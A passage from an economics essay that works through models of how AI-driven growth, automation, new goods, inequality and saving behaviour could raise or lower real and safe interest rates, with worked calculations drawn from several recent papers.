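If machines also improve, the return keeps rising. Improvements of 5 per cent a year would raise a gross return of 35 per cent to 70 per cent in 14 years. Trammell and Korinek found that saving cannot fall so low that growth stops accelerating, as long as θ stays below some fixed limit. For savers to slow the acceleration, θ would have to rise quickly and without bound as people became richer.

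AI might instead automate research while production still needs workers. Capital's share would then stay near a third and the first table would apply. Trammell and Korinek describe a standard model in which new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Under a common estimate of how fast this happens, automating research raises long-run productivity growth from a third of population growth to a half. If the population grows at 1 per cent a year, productivity growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year, which would hardly change the return on capital. Before that, productivity would grow faster for a time while spending on research rose rapidly. The evidence on research productivity is more favourable in software, where automated research could speed itself up.

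### What would pull the return down

Tasks that only people can do are the most obvious obstacle. Suppose machines in Korinek and Suh's model can do 90 per cent of tasks and then stop improving. While there are fewer than nine units of capital per worker, some people still do automated tasks alongside machines, and capital earns the full 40 per cent. Above nine units, workers do only the remaining 10 per cent of tasks and become the bottleneck. The return falls to about 20 per cent at 36 units per worker and 4 per cent at 90, where it equals ρ and households have no reason to add more capital. Output is by then about twelve times its starting level (own arithmetic). With such a bottleneck, the economy could have a large boom with very high interest rates, but both would be temporary.

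Korinek and Suh modelled a similar scenario, in which many tasks are automated rapidly but the difficult ones take much longer. Wages collapse at first because there is too little capital to employ everyone on the tasks that only humans can do. By around year nine, the economy has built enough machines for labour to become scarce again, and the return on capital falls below its maximum. A lender who bought a thirty-year bond at the start would be wrong to assume that the early rates would last.

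Growth can still be fast if some tasks always remain for people, provided automation continues. With the paper's parameters, if machines took over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1 per cent, output would grow by about 10 per cent a year and the return on capital would be about 24 per cent (own arithmetic).

Land, minerals and energy could also become scarce, since machines cannot make more land. Korinek and Suh gave fixed resources a 10 per cent share of output and let automation proceed with no other technical progress. In their model, capital accumulates until its net return falls to ρ, which they set at 4 per cent, and growth stops. Trammell and Korinek also include a fixed resource but let general productivity keep rising, so growth settles at the rate of productivity growth divided by the resource share. Productivity growth that gives 2 per cent output growth today,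 when capital's share is a third, would give 27 per cent if automation raised that share to 95 per cent and land received the other 5. With θ = 1 and ρ = 1 per cent, the return on capital would then be about 28 per cent (own arithmetic).

The two results differ more because of technical progress than because of the size of the resource share. Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, and people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But that income share reflects current demand. If machines cannot easily replace resources, the resource share would rise as output grew, and the return on capital would fall as capital's share shrank. This could happen long before energy use approached the limit set by sunlight, for instance if power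 lines and mines took a decade to build.

Slow construction is one example of an adjustment cost, an expense that comes from expanding quickly. Firms that build ten data centres at once bid up the pay of electricians, wait for transformers and leave finished buildings idle. If it takes 1.50 dollars of output to put one dollar's worth of machinery to work, the gross return in the capital-only economy falls from 35 to 23 per cent and the net return from 30 to 18. With θ = 1, growth falls from 29 to 17 per cent (own arithmetic). The cost probably rises with the speed of expansion, so it would reduce returns most in the early years of a boom.

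A falling price of machines can also keep the real interest rate, measured in consumer goods, well below the return counted in machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human labour, but consumer goods still need people. If the production of consumer goods is Cobb-Douglas, consumption grows only α times as fast as the stock of machines. Suppose machines earn a net return of 30 per cent a year, counted in machines, with α at one third, θ at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent. The number of machines then grows by 29 per cent a year and consumption by 9.7 per cent. The price of a machine in consumer goods falls by about 19 per cent a year, and the real interest rate is 10.7 per cent (own arithmetic). Total output could appear to grow explosively while the real rate stayed close to what 10 per cent growth implies.

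Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the exact Cobb-Douglas form. Consumption would eventually speed up too if machines were a slightly better substitute for people in making consumer goods, and labour would hold it back further if they were a slightly worse one. A middle case that lasts only a decade or two could still be important for interest rates over the next thirty years.

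### From the return on capital to the safe rate

A lender to the government doesn't receive what a factory earns. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, modelled the gap for the advanced economies as a group. With φ for the ratio of prices to costs, τ for the tax rate on capital income and ς for the extra return that investors demand on risky assets, his equation for the safe rate is

r = (1 − τ)(αY/(φK) − δ) − ς.

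A 20 per cent markup lowers the 42 per cent return at 30 per cent growth to 34 per cent, a 25 per cent tax lowers it to 25 per cent, and a risk premium of 4.5 points, Rachel's value for recent decades, leaves a safe rate of 21 per cent. At 2 per cent growth the same deductions give a safe rate of −2.4 per cent, well below the TIPS yields quoted earlier, so the deductions are probably too large. Even so, the safe rate at 30 per cent growth is nearly five times the record TIPS yield (own arithmetic).

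Market power has a second effect, which raises the safe rate. Savers can buy shares, which are claims on profits, instead of financing new machines. Rachel therefore includes the value of future profits in the assets that savers must hold. If profits grow at rate g forever and investors discount them at the safe rate r plus ς, their value grows without limit as r + ς falls towards g. Savings are finite, so r must stay above g − ς. With Rachel's assumptions for 2050, this floor is 1.4 − 4.5 = −3.1 per cent, too low to matter in practice. With 30 per cent growth and the same ς, it would be 25.5 per cent.

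This floor is much higher than the 6.7 per cent derived from investment, and it holds even if capital's share stays at a third. The same reasoning applies to land whose rent keeps pace with output. But the reasoning assumes that growth lasts forever and that today's shareholders will own the profits of tomorrow's firms. If growth of 30 per cent lasted twenty years and then returned to normal, profits would be 190 times as large at the end, and investors who discounted them at 7 per cent would still put a finite value on shares, about sixty times the normal level (own arithmetic, with normal growth at 2 per cent). The floor also depends on the risk premium, which Rachel takes as given. If the premium rose to 25 points during a boom, the floor at 30 per cent growth would be only 5 per cent.

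The safe rate can also rise above the return on capital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models the years before a breakthrough that raises productivity growth to 30 per cent and replaces all human workers with AI. After the breakthrough, the model behaves like the one at the start of this section. With θ = 1, the rate is about 31 per cent and investment takes about 35 per cent of output (own arithmetic from the paper's parameters). Before the breakthrough, households know that the income from AI labour will go to those who own the most capital when it happens, so they accept a low return on machines to get a larger share later. Bonds give no such claim, so borrowers have to pay lenders a higher rate. When AI labour is allocated to households in proportion to their capital, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared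 with about 3 per cent when the allocation doesn't depend on capital ownership.

Maresca points out that the households in his model all believe AI forecasters' timelines, while most real households do not. His result also depends on a fixed supply of AI labour. If owners could build as many AI workers as they liked after the breakthrough, the capital they held on the day it happened would matter much less.

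### Smaller booms in models fitted to today's economy

Automation can raise the return on capital even without much faster growth, because it increases capital's share of income, α. Suppose α rises from one third to 0.4 while growth stays at 2 per cent. With the capital stock unchanged, the return rises from 4.3 to 6.2 per cent. People then save more. If the Ramsey rule holds exactly, they continue until the capital stock reaches 4.3 years of output and the return is back at 4.3 per cent (own arithmetic), because under that rule only growth and preferences affect the long-run rate.

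This last step assumes that households plan as though they will live forever. If people instead save for retirement and then spend the money, they will hold more wealth only if the return is higher, so part of the increase in the return is permanent. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) built a model with this kind of capital supply to study how automation changes returns and, through them, inequality. Rachel's newer model also has workers who retire and eventually die, and he uses it to estimate the neutral rate.

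For 2025, that model gives a safe neutral rate of about 0.6 per cent in the advanced economies, with a plausible range of 0 to 1.2, and a slight decline afterwards. In Rachel's AI scenario, productivity grows 0.75 percentage points faster for ten years and 0.25 points faster after that. Markups rise by 2 points, labour's share of income falls by up to 1.1 points, and the neutral rate rises by about one percentage point over several years. With Rachel's θ = 2, the Ramsey rule alone would add 1.5 points during the fast decade and 0.5 afterwards (own arithmetic), so this simpler theory gives a similar result.

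The size of the effect depends on who gets the extra growth. In a comment published with Rachel's paper, the economist Adrien Auclert compared Rachel's model with one of the United States that he built with colleagues. Slower productivity growth lowered the neutral rate by 2.15 percentage points between 1970 and 2050 in Rachel's model, but by 1.03 points between 1965 and 2024 in Auclert's. In Rachel's model, growth raises everyone's pay during their working lives, so people who expect a boom save less and interest rates rise. In Auclert's, growth raises the starting pay of each new generation but does not change how their pay grows afterwards, so people already at work have no reason to save less.

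## New goods, satiation and the value of an extra dollar

Rachel's and Auclert's models differ on who gets the extra growth, but both assume, like the Ramsey rule, that people value an extra dollar less as they consume more. Growth raises the interest rate only through this fall in marginal utility, so the rule also has a form that does not mention growth:

r = ρ + the yearly rate at which marginal utility falls.

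The term θg is a guess about how fast marginal utility falls when consumption grows at rate g. Chow and colleagues name two cases in which this guess could be completely wrong. New goods might keep an extra dollar as valuable as before, or people might care only about how their consumption compares with other people's. In either case, the real rate could be about 1 per cent even with 30 per cent growth.

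### More candles or an antibiotic

A clerk in 1800 burns one candle each evening. A second would let him read for another hour, but a tenth would add almost nothing. If he expects to afford fifty candles an evening in ten years, he has no reason to save. He would rather borrow to buy the second candle now, and he would lend only at a very high interest rate. But if he expects that in ten years a shop will sell a medicine that cures infections, he would set money aside even at no interest, because it might save his child's life.

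*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the case of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. No quantity of the goods on sale in his lifetime could have done for him what a course of antibiotics does.

Interest rates, though, depend on the value of an extra dollar, and antibiotics are cheap. Rothschild might have paid most of his fortune for the first course and nothing for the second. Once he had bought the first for a few shillings, an extra pound would have been worth about as much to him as before, except that he would have had more years in which to spend it. A new good can therefore raise well-being enormously while barely affecting interest rates. New goods hold rates down only if people can keep spending more on them, as they can on a long and expensive medical treatment.

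### A range of goods that grows with income

The economist Philip Trammell has turned this idea into a formal model. In a 2023 paper, he criticises growth models for treating a larger quantity of existing products as equivalent to new products (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Growth models and new goods*, 2023). In a talk on the same subject, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society whose only consumption good is the horse. More horses bring people closer to some maximum level of well-being, but a middle-class person today is probably better off than that maximum. If so, no number of horses is equivalent to a modern basket of goods, and well-being cannot depend on a single quantity called consumption.

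In his model a household spends C in total on N kinds of goods. Each costs the same, so the household spends C/N on each. Well-being from each good rises with a smoothing parameter θ above 1, and no amount of one good makes up for the lack of another. Total well-being is N × u(C/N), and its derivative with respect to C is u′(C/N). The value of an extra dollar therefore depends only on spending per good. If the number of goods grows at rate n,

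r = ρ + θ(g − n).

Suppose a household spends 40,000 dollars a year on 100 kinds of goods, 400 dollars on each. After ten years of 30 per cent annual growth, it spends 551,000 dollars a year. If the number of kinds has grown just as fast, there are now 1,379 and the household still spends 400 dollars on each. An extra dollar is then worth the same as at the start, so the interest rate is ρ. The table gives the interest rate for other values of n, with consumption growing at 30 per cent and ρ at 1 per cent, calculated from the exact formula (own arithmetic).

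| Growth in the range of goods | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 71% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 20% | 9% | 19% |
| 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 35% | −3% | −6% |

The model also offers an answer to the risk-free rate puzzle. At 2 per cent growth and with θ = 10, the value from British mortgages, Trammell's formula gives an interest rate of 23 per cent if the range of goods is fixed. If the range grows by 1.8 per cent a year, the formula gives 2.91 per cent, the actual ten-year TIPS yield. People can then dislike risk strongly at any given moment and still save for a richer future, because they expect to have more things to spend money on.

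But new goods have accompanied growth for a long time, so today's interest rates already reflect them. In this calibration the range of goods grows 90 per cent as fast as consumption. At that ratio, 30 per cent growth would imply an interest rate of about 30 per cent, whichever θ is chosen to fit today's yield (own arithmetic, linear formula). To bring the rate down to 5 per cent with θ = 10, the range would have to grow 99 per cent as fast as consumption. AI would therefore have to make the range of goods grow faster relative to consumption, and few economists have tried to estimate whether it would.

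The calibration is sensitive to the starting point. Trammell and Jones used a real interest rate of 0.9 per cent, the average inflation-adjusted return on US Treasury bills between 1940 and 2024 plus one percentage point. With ρ at 1 per cent, this implies that the marginal utility of an inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 0.1 per cent a year, although consumption grew by about 2 per cent a year. With θ = 1 and no new goods, marginal utility would have fallen by four fifths over the period (own arithmetic). On this reading, new goods offset the entire effect of consumption growth on marginal utility. If they kept doing so at 30 per cent growth, the interest rate would stay near 1 per cent.

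This does not show that new goods explain low rates, because Trammell and Jones inferred the path of marginal utility from the low rates themselves. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell acknowledges a rival explanation, that people saved as a precaution against a collapse in consumption that never came. Saving of that kind would not necessarily keep rates low during a boom.

### Better goods at the same price

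*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 Marginal Revolution post, presents a short argument by Nicholas Decker that interest rates could fall as artificial general intelligence approaches. Growth increases the quantity of what people consume and also expands the range of things they can consume. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improved goods and left their prices unchanged, Decker argues, a dollar would buy more well-being later than now, so people would save more, which could push rates down.

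Better quality at the same price supports Decker's conclusion only if θ is below 1 or the improvements let people do things they could not do before. Suppose a television that is twice as good is equivalent to two televisions. With θ = 1, a dollar then buys twice as many units, but each additional unit is worth half as much, so an extra dollar is worth what it was before. With θ = 2, it is worth half as much.

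The real rate can be high even when the value of an extra dollar stays constant. Suppose quality rises by 30 per cent a year, prices and money incomes stay the same, and θ is 1. A dollar loan then pays ρ, which is 1 per cent. But each dollar buys 30 per cent more quality a year later, so the real return is 31 per cent (own arithmetic), which is again the Ramsey rate.

One reply to *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that new goods matter but argues that historically they have "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility. If the same happens in an AI boom, real rates would rise by less than the Ramsey rule implies, but bond yields would still carry information about expected growth.

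The physicist Jess Riedel made a related objection in a comment on Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. He thinks the surprising results come from the shape of the utility function, and that a model in which every good has always been available gives the same results. He sees little reason to think that productivity gains from AI would reveal stranger features of human wants than earlier gains did, so he takes the past as a reasonable guide.

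### Caring about what others have

If people want a large house mainly because their neighbours have one, a boom that gives everyone a larger house need not reduce the desire for an even larger one. Chow and colleagues show that if well-being depended only on the difference between a person's consumption and the average, growth would not affect the real rate at all, but this result is fragile. The table assumes that everybody is alike, consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, θ is 2 and ρ is 1 per cent (own arithmetic).

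| What well-being depends on | Value of an extra dollar after consumption rises tenfold | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own consumption | 1/100 | 71% |
| Own consumption minus 90% of the average | 1/100 | 71% |
| Own consumption divided by the average | 1/10 | 31% |
| Own consumption minus the average | unchanged | 1% |

In the second row, people care a great deal about how their consumption compares with others', yet the rate is as high as in the first row because 10 per cent of everyone's consumption still counts for its own sake, and that part grows as fast as the total. In the third row, only relative position matters. Since everybody is ten times richer, it takes ten times as many dollars to get 1 per cent ahead of the neighbours, so an extra dollar buys a tenth as much status. The rate is unchanged only in the last case, which requires people to value a lead of 1,000 dollars over their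 neighbours equally whether the neighbours spend 40,000 or 400,000.

People may also compare their consumption with their own past. Trammell gives the example of expensive tastes, which make a dollar worth more to someone who has grown used to spending. According to the studies that Chow and colleagues cite, the real rate still rises with growth when people form such habits.

The evidence on comparisons with others concerns particular products. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues note that people who stay off social media can be excluded, and that people without luxury brands can seem to have low status. They developed a welfare measure that counts such losses to non-users and applied it to TikTok and Instagram. Their work supports the view that some goods are worth more because others have them, but it does not show what share of all spending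 works this way. Other goods, such as a warm house or a cure for cancer, are valuable whatever other people have.

### Running out of things to want

Marginal utility could also fall faster than it does in the Ramsey rule. Suppose well-being is 1 − e^(−x), where x is consumption, so it approaches a maximum of 1. A person then behaves as if θ were equal to x, so someone with x = 14 behaves as if θ were 14. If consumption starts at 1 and grows by 30 per cent a year, the one-year real rate is 36 per cent in the first year, 208 per cent in the sixth and about 6,200 per cent in the eleventh (own arithmetic, with ρ at 1 per cent). The rate rises without limit as long as growth continues.

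These numbers lose their practical meaning once people have nearly everything they want, because the interest rate compares the value of a dollar now with its value later, and both are then close to zero. Trammell and Jones suggest that this may already be true of Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos. Such a person has no urge to spend more today, however rich they expect to be tomorrow, and may be willing to lend at almost any rate. Rates rise while people approach satiation, but people who have reached it could push rates down again. If everything were free, nobody would need to borrow.

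New goods could delay satiation indefinitely. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy in which the well-being from any single good has an upper limit, but there is always another good to buy. He compares this to books, where anyone can open the Canterbury Tales in as many browser windows as they like, so people spend their money on new books instead. In his numerical example, each good eventually becomes free, spending moves to the next ones, and measured output grows by a constant 400 per cent a year.

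The real rate is high in the example despite the many new goods. People spend the same amount of money every year, and an extra dollar always adds the same well-being, so the nominal interest rate is ρ. Prices fall at 400 per cent a year, continuously compounded, so the real rate is ρ plus 400 per cent. If the same economy developed more slowly, with measured growth of 30 per cent, the real rate would be 31 per cent (own arithmetic). These rates match the Ramsey rule with θ = 1, even though the well-being anyone can get from a single good is limited.

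In Trammell's earlier model, growth brought new goods at constant prices. In this one, growth also makes existing goods cheaper, and the interest rate depends on the mix of the two.

### Which price index?

The real rate also depends on how statisticians measure prices. In the television example, quality rises 30 per cent a year at unchanged prices. If the official index included all of the improvement, it would record falling prices, and inflation-linked bonds would yield 31 per cent. If it ignored quality, it would record no inflation and the same bonds would yield 1 per cent, though bondholders would receive the same number of dollars in both cases.

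City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* reports that $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922 and an all-silk dress with a more ornate cut in 1928. An index that used only the price would record no change.

Free services are even harder to measure. A new good is missing from the index until it goes on sale, and if it is free from the start, its share of spending is zero. Trammell describes the GDP-B project, which asks people how much money they would accept to give up such products. If the index misses these gains, it overstates inflation and understates the real return. For example, if it overstates inflation by one percentage point, a TIPS yield of 2.91 per cent means a true real return of about 3.9 per cent.

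The error also makes measured growth too low by the same amount. With θ = 1 the two errors cancel, and measured rates follow measured growth as the Ramsey rule implies. With θ = 2 the measured rate is one percentage point higher than measured growth implies for every point of missed growth (own arithmetic). Poor price indices can therefore explain a low TIPS yield only if θ is below 1.

Surveys cannot fully solve the problem. Trammell quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed valuing a new good by asking how much extra income would make a person equally well off without it. For someone in the horse-owning society who is offered a smartphone, no amount may be enough. In that case, no index can express today's consumption in units of the earlier society's consumption, and the real rate between the two dates has no single correct value.

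Technology can also advance rapidly without much measured growth. In Trammell's 2025 example, each extra unit of one good adds less well-being than the last, while every unit of a second, newly invented good adds the same amount. For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 per cent a year, and all the extra output is the second good. The real rate stays at 1 per cent because the marginal utility of the second good never falls. Then productivity stops growing in the second good and starts growing by 100 per cent a year in the first. The first good makes up only a sixty-seventh of spending, so measured growth drops to 1.5 per cent and the real rate is about 2.5 per cent (own arithmetic, with ρ at 1 per cent). Trammell does not regard this as a strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation, but it does mean that yields can be low despite dramatic technical progress if people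 spend most of their money on goods that are not improving.

### What firms would have to pay

Savers who expect enough new goods would accept a return of 1 per cent. But as long as production still needs workers, the return on capital at 30 per cent growth cannot fall below 6.7 per cent.

New goods lower the interest rate by making people save more, and saving rises steeply as the range of goods grows faster. With θ = 2 and 30 per cent growth, people invest 15 per cent of output if there are no new goods, 25 per cent if the range of goods grows by 10 per cent a year, and 50 per cent if it grows by 20 per cent. If the range grew by 26.5 per cent a year, people would have to invest all output and consume nothing (own arithmetic), so steady 30 per cent growth is impossible in this economy if the range grows any faster than that.

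When machines can do all the work, new goods change how fast the economy grows but not the return. In the earlier example with a 30 per cent return and θ = 2, expanding the range of goods by 10 per cent a year raises economic growth from 14.5 to 24.5 per cent and investment from 56 to 84 per cent of output (own arithmetic, continuous compounding).

The floor can disappear if machines become steadily cheaper relative to consumer goods. This is plausible if new products keep appearing, since a product is often scarce and expensive at first, while machines might be building ever cheaper machines. Without this change in relative prices, new goods would have to transform spending to have much effect. Even if the range of goods grew by 20 per cent a year, making it six times as large after ten years, the return on capital would be 19 per cent with θ = 2. Subtracting Rachel's risk premium of 4.5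 points would leave a safe rate of about 14 per cent, more than three times the record TIPS yield.

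## Whose consumption grows: owners, workers and savers

The Ramsey rule uses a single growth rate of consumption, as if everyone's consumption grew equally fast. If machines replace workers, the machines' owners may get rich quickly while other incomes stand still or fall. The Euler equation holds for each household separately, so households with different prospects would require very different interest rates to save.

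Suppose owners account for 30 of every 100 dollars of consumption and workers for the other 70. If nobody borrowed or lent, owners' consumption would grow by 20 per cent next year and workers' would fall by 2 per cent. With θ = 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, an owner would lend only at an interest rate of about 21 per cent or more, while a worker would be willing to save at −1 per cent. Total consumption would grow by 4.6 per cent, and applying the Ramsey rule to that total gives an interest rate of 5.6 per cent, which matches neither group's rate (own arithmetic, here and in the table).

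Yet if owners and workers could freely borrow from and lend to each other, the interest rate would be 5.6 per cent. At any interest rate between −1 and 21 per cent, owners want to borrow and workers want to lend. With a loan, owners spend more this year and less next year, while workers do the opposite, so the growth rates of their consumption move closer together. The table assumes that people plan for these two years only.

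| Workers lend, per 100 dollars of total consumption | Rate at which workers would lend more | Rate owners would pay to borrow more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0% | 21.2% |
| 1 dollar | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| 2.2 dollars | 5.6% | 5.6% |

After loans of 2.2 dollars, everyone's consumption grows by 4.6 per cent. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, state the general principle that when people can trade claims on every possible future, they all end up with the same trade-off between consumption now and later, and bond yields then depend only on total consumption.

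Unequal growth therefore doesn't lower the safe rate by itself. If the two groups could trade freely with each other, it would raise the rate over time, because the fast-growing group's share of total income would keep rising. If one group's income kept growing by 20 per cent a year and the other's kept shrinking by 2 per cent, total consumption would grow by 14 per cent in the tenth year, and the safe rate would be 15 per cent (own arithmetic).

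### What could stop owners from borrowing

The safe rate stays near −1 per cent only if something keeps the gap in the first row of the table open. A limit on credit could do this, but only if owners have almost no safe bonds left. Owners may struggle to borrow because much of their wealth may be stakes in private companies that banks won't accept as security. But an owner who can't get a loan can still sell a government bond to a worker, which has the same effect. In the example, owners would need to sell only 2.2 dollars' worth for every 100 dollars of consumption.

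If workers in the example instead spend everything they earn, only owners can hold the government's debt, and the safe rate is 21 per cent, far above what average growth implies. The safe rate stays low only when the people with poor prospects hold the bonds.

Risk is a better candidate than credit limits because it changes what owners want. Suppose an owner has an 80 per cent chance that consumption rises by 40 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that the company fails and consumption falls by 60 per cent. Average growth is still 20 per cent. But an extra dollar would be worth two and a half times as much to the owner after a failure as it is today, so the owner would accept a return of −5.7 per cent on a safe bond (own arithmetic) and would not want to owe workers a fixed sum next year.

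At 30 per cent growth, machines would earn about 42 per cent a year, so companies would also want to borrow from workers at 1 or 2 per cent to buy more machines. Government bonds could keep paying almost nothing only if workers saw lending to companies as risky or companies were afraid to take on the debt.

### Workers who cannot insure their jobs

Workers may also save more because any of them could lose their job. Suppose a worker has a 90 per cent chance of consuming 10 per cent more next year and a 10 per cent chance of losing the job and consuming half as much. Average consumption across such workers grows by 4 per cent, and for that average the Ramsey rule with θ = 1 gives a rate of 5.0 per cent. A worker who bears the risk alone would be willing to save at −0.8 per cent. With θ = 2, the two rates are 9.2 per cent and −11.7 per cent (own arithmetic). The gap widens because, under the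 usual utility function, a higher θ also makes people more averse to risk.

The rate is lower here because workers are not insured against losing their jobs. If the workers who kept their jobs paid benefits to those who lost theirs, so that losing a job cut consumption by 20 per cent instead of 50, the rate with θ = 1 would be 4.3 per cent (own arithmetic). Unemployment insurance could therefore raise the safe rate by several percentage points without any change in technology.

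This precautionary saving also ends once the feared event happens. Workers who expect to lose their jobs buy bonds, then sell them to cover living expenses after they are laid off. A wave of automation could therefore lower safe rates in the years before the layoffs and raise them afterwards.

The investment firm State Street expects AI to raise the return on capital and equilibrium real rates, and thinks extra saving by people worried about their jobs will offset this only marginally. By contrast, PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* finds little empirical support for the common view that AI will push the neutral rate up. Neither firm is assessing growth of 30 per cent a year.

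### Winners who are not yet in the market

Owners in the first example could try to borrow, but somebody who will found a hugely successful company in 2035 can't borrow against its profits today, and nobody can buy shares in it yet. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas built this into a 2012 model of innovation, in which new firms take business from existing ones and today's investors can't hedge the loss by owning the new firms.

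Chen (2026) applies the idea to AI in *Hedging the Singularity*. A typical household trades public shares, while a separate group of AI owners holds private capital that the household cannot buy. Each year there is some chance of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. Because the household prices every traded asset, its losses determine the prices even though the economy has grown. Chen studies the high price of AI shares, which gain when the household loses, but the same assumptions also imply a safe rate.

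The table shows that rate for Chen's parameters, with θ = 4, ordinary growth of 2 per cent and no extinction risk (own calculations).

| Yearly chance of the leap | Household keeps its share | Household's share halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 1% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 22.6% | −7.3% |

The rates are high even without AI, which is the risk-free rate puzzle again, so the direction of change is more informative than the level. The same leap in technology raises the safe rate if the household shares in the gains and lowers it if the gains go to others.

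AI agents wrote the body of this paper from Chen's outline. Chen says in the preface that one proposition, about whether investors would want to block AI, is wrong as written, but the pricing formula does not depend on it.

The rate falls below its ordinary level only if the household becomes poorer in absolute terms. When total consumption rises by half, the household must lose more than a third of its share for this to happen. Faster growth requires a much larger loss. After ten years of 30 per cent growth, total consumption is 13.8 times as large, and a group that began with 70 per cent of it would be back at its original level of consumption if its share had fallen to about 5 per cent (own arithmetic).

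How much of the gain investors can buy also matters. Anyone can buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but few can buy a founder's stake in a private AI company. According to Chen, most of the extra value of AI shares would disappear if the household could trade these private stakes too. Being able to trade them would also remove the downward pressure on the safe rate, because the household would then own part of whatever displaced it.

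### Owners who want wealth more than spending

All these arguments rely on bondholders being poor or frightened. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, instead derives a lower interest rate from the saving of people who are rich and confident. In the model, AI moves income from workers to owners, who save more of each extra dollar, partly because they like being wealthy. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this mechanism works even if most people expect to consume more.

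In Caballero's model, the owners' well-being depends on log consumption plus ω times their wealth W, where ω measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. Their version of the Ramsey rule is

r = ρ + g − ωc,

where c is their consumption. An owner who enjoys holding another dollar will hold it at a lower interest rate. When growth has ended and wealth has settled, the rate is

r = ρ / (1 + ωW).

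With ρ at 4 per cent and ωW equal to 1, that is 2 per cent. If the owners' wealth were four times as large, it would be 0.8 per cent (own arithmetic).

The low rate applies to an economy that has finished growing. In Caballero's formulas, ωc is always smaller than ρ once wealth has settled, and smaller still while consumption is rising to its settled level. So during a boom in which the owners' consumption grows by 20 per cent a year, r stays above 20 per cent. Caballero also finds that investment demand raises the rate during the boom and abundant saving lowers it afterwards.

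Long bond yields would reflect both periods. If the rate were 20 per cent for five years and 0.8 per cent for the next twenty-five, a thirty-year bond would yield about 3.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without the boom. If the rate were 10 per cent for only two years before falling to 0.8 per cent, the bond would yield 1.4 per cent (own arithmetic, ignoring any term premium). Long yields therefore fall if the boom is short and modest and a long period of abundant capital follows, but rise if the boom is long and explosive. Caballero reads the fall in long-term yields around AI model releases as a sign that investors expect capital to become more abundant eventually.

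The model produces a low interest rate only under two further conditions. First, something such as data or electricity must limit AI capital, because otherwise the economy has no high-capital resting point where the rate could settle. Second, investors must overvalue AI for long enough to pay for the necessary machines. If the optimism fades too early, capital shrinks back to its old level and the interest rate returns to where it began. In both cases wages never fall below their starting level, so the model poorly describes an economy where machines make most workers redundant. Caballero's numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data.

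### When wages pay for the saving

The same shift of income from workers to owners raises interest rates if the owners are retired people who spend what they have. Economists study this with overlapping-generations models, in which each generation works and saves when young, then owns the capital and lives off it when old. Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and several co-authors have used such models to study robots. When robots lower wages, the young have less to save, so the next generation starts with fewer machines.

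The simplest model of this type shows how strong the effect can be. People work for one period of thirty years and are retired for another thirty, machines wear out completely over that time, and θ is 1. With ρ at 1 per cent a year, the young save about 43 per cent of their wages, whatever the interest rate. Capital earns the share α of output, so the return is

1 + R = αY′ / (0.43 × (1 − α) × Y),

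where Y is output now, Y′ is output a generation later and R is the return over the whole thirty years. A rise in α increases the numerator and shrinks the wages out of which people save. The table converts the result into annual rates (own arithmetic).

| Capital's share of income | Rate at 2% growth | Rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.5% | 31% |
| One half | 4.9% | 34% |
| 70% | 7.9% | 38% |
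| 90% | 12.9% | 44% |

In the 2 per cent column, automation raises the interest rate by more than ten percentage points even though growth is no faster. Savers who planned as though they lived forever would eventually reverse the whole increase.

Automation raises the interest rate so much here because all saving comes out of wages. Bequests would weaken the effect, since children who inherit shares don't need a salary to own capital. Wealth is concentrated among people who leave large bequests, so the table probably overstates the effect. But many households save for retirement out of their wages, and a boom that cut those wages would reduce demand for bonds.

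### A race for AI labour

Maresca finds higher rates for a different reason. In his 2025 model, described earlier, households build up capital before the breakthrough to secure more of the AI labour that will replace all workers. A household's share is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is its capital when the breakthrough happens, K is the average household's capital and λ sets how strongly the share depends on wealth. With λ = 0, all households get the same amount. A household with 10 per cent more capital than the others gets 10 per cent more AI labour if λ = 1 and 46 per cent more if λ = 4 (own arithmetic).

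Capital is then worth more than the rent it earns, because it also gives its owner a claim on future income from AI labour. With Maresca's parameters, that income is worth about 97 times a household's current annual consumption, while the household's capital is worth about 9.5 times. If λ is 1, each dollar of capital therefore carries a claim worth about ten dollars on the day of the breakthrough. Before people change their behaviour, a 1 per cent chance that the breakthrough comes next year is worth about 10 cents per dollar of capital, several times the ordinary return of 2.8 per cent (own arithmetic).

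Households respond by saving around 80 per cent of output in the first year, compared with 29 per cent in normal times. The households are identical and all save at the same rate, so none ends up with a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

The extra saving pays for more machines, which lowers the rent each one earns. Machines also give their owners a claim on AI labour, which bonds do not. If bonds paid only the same rent, every household would borrow as much as possible to buy machines. The bond rate has to rise above the rent until that stops being worthwhile.

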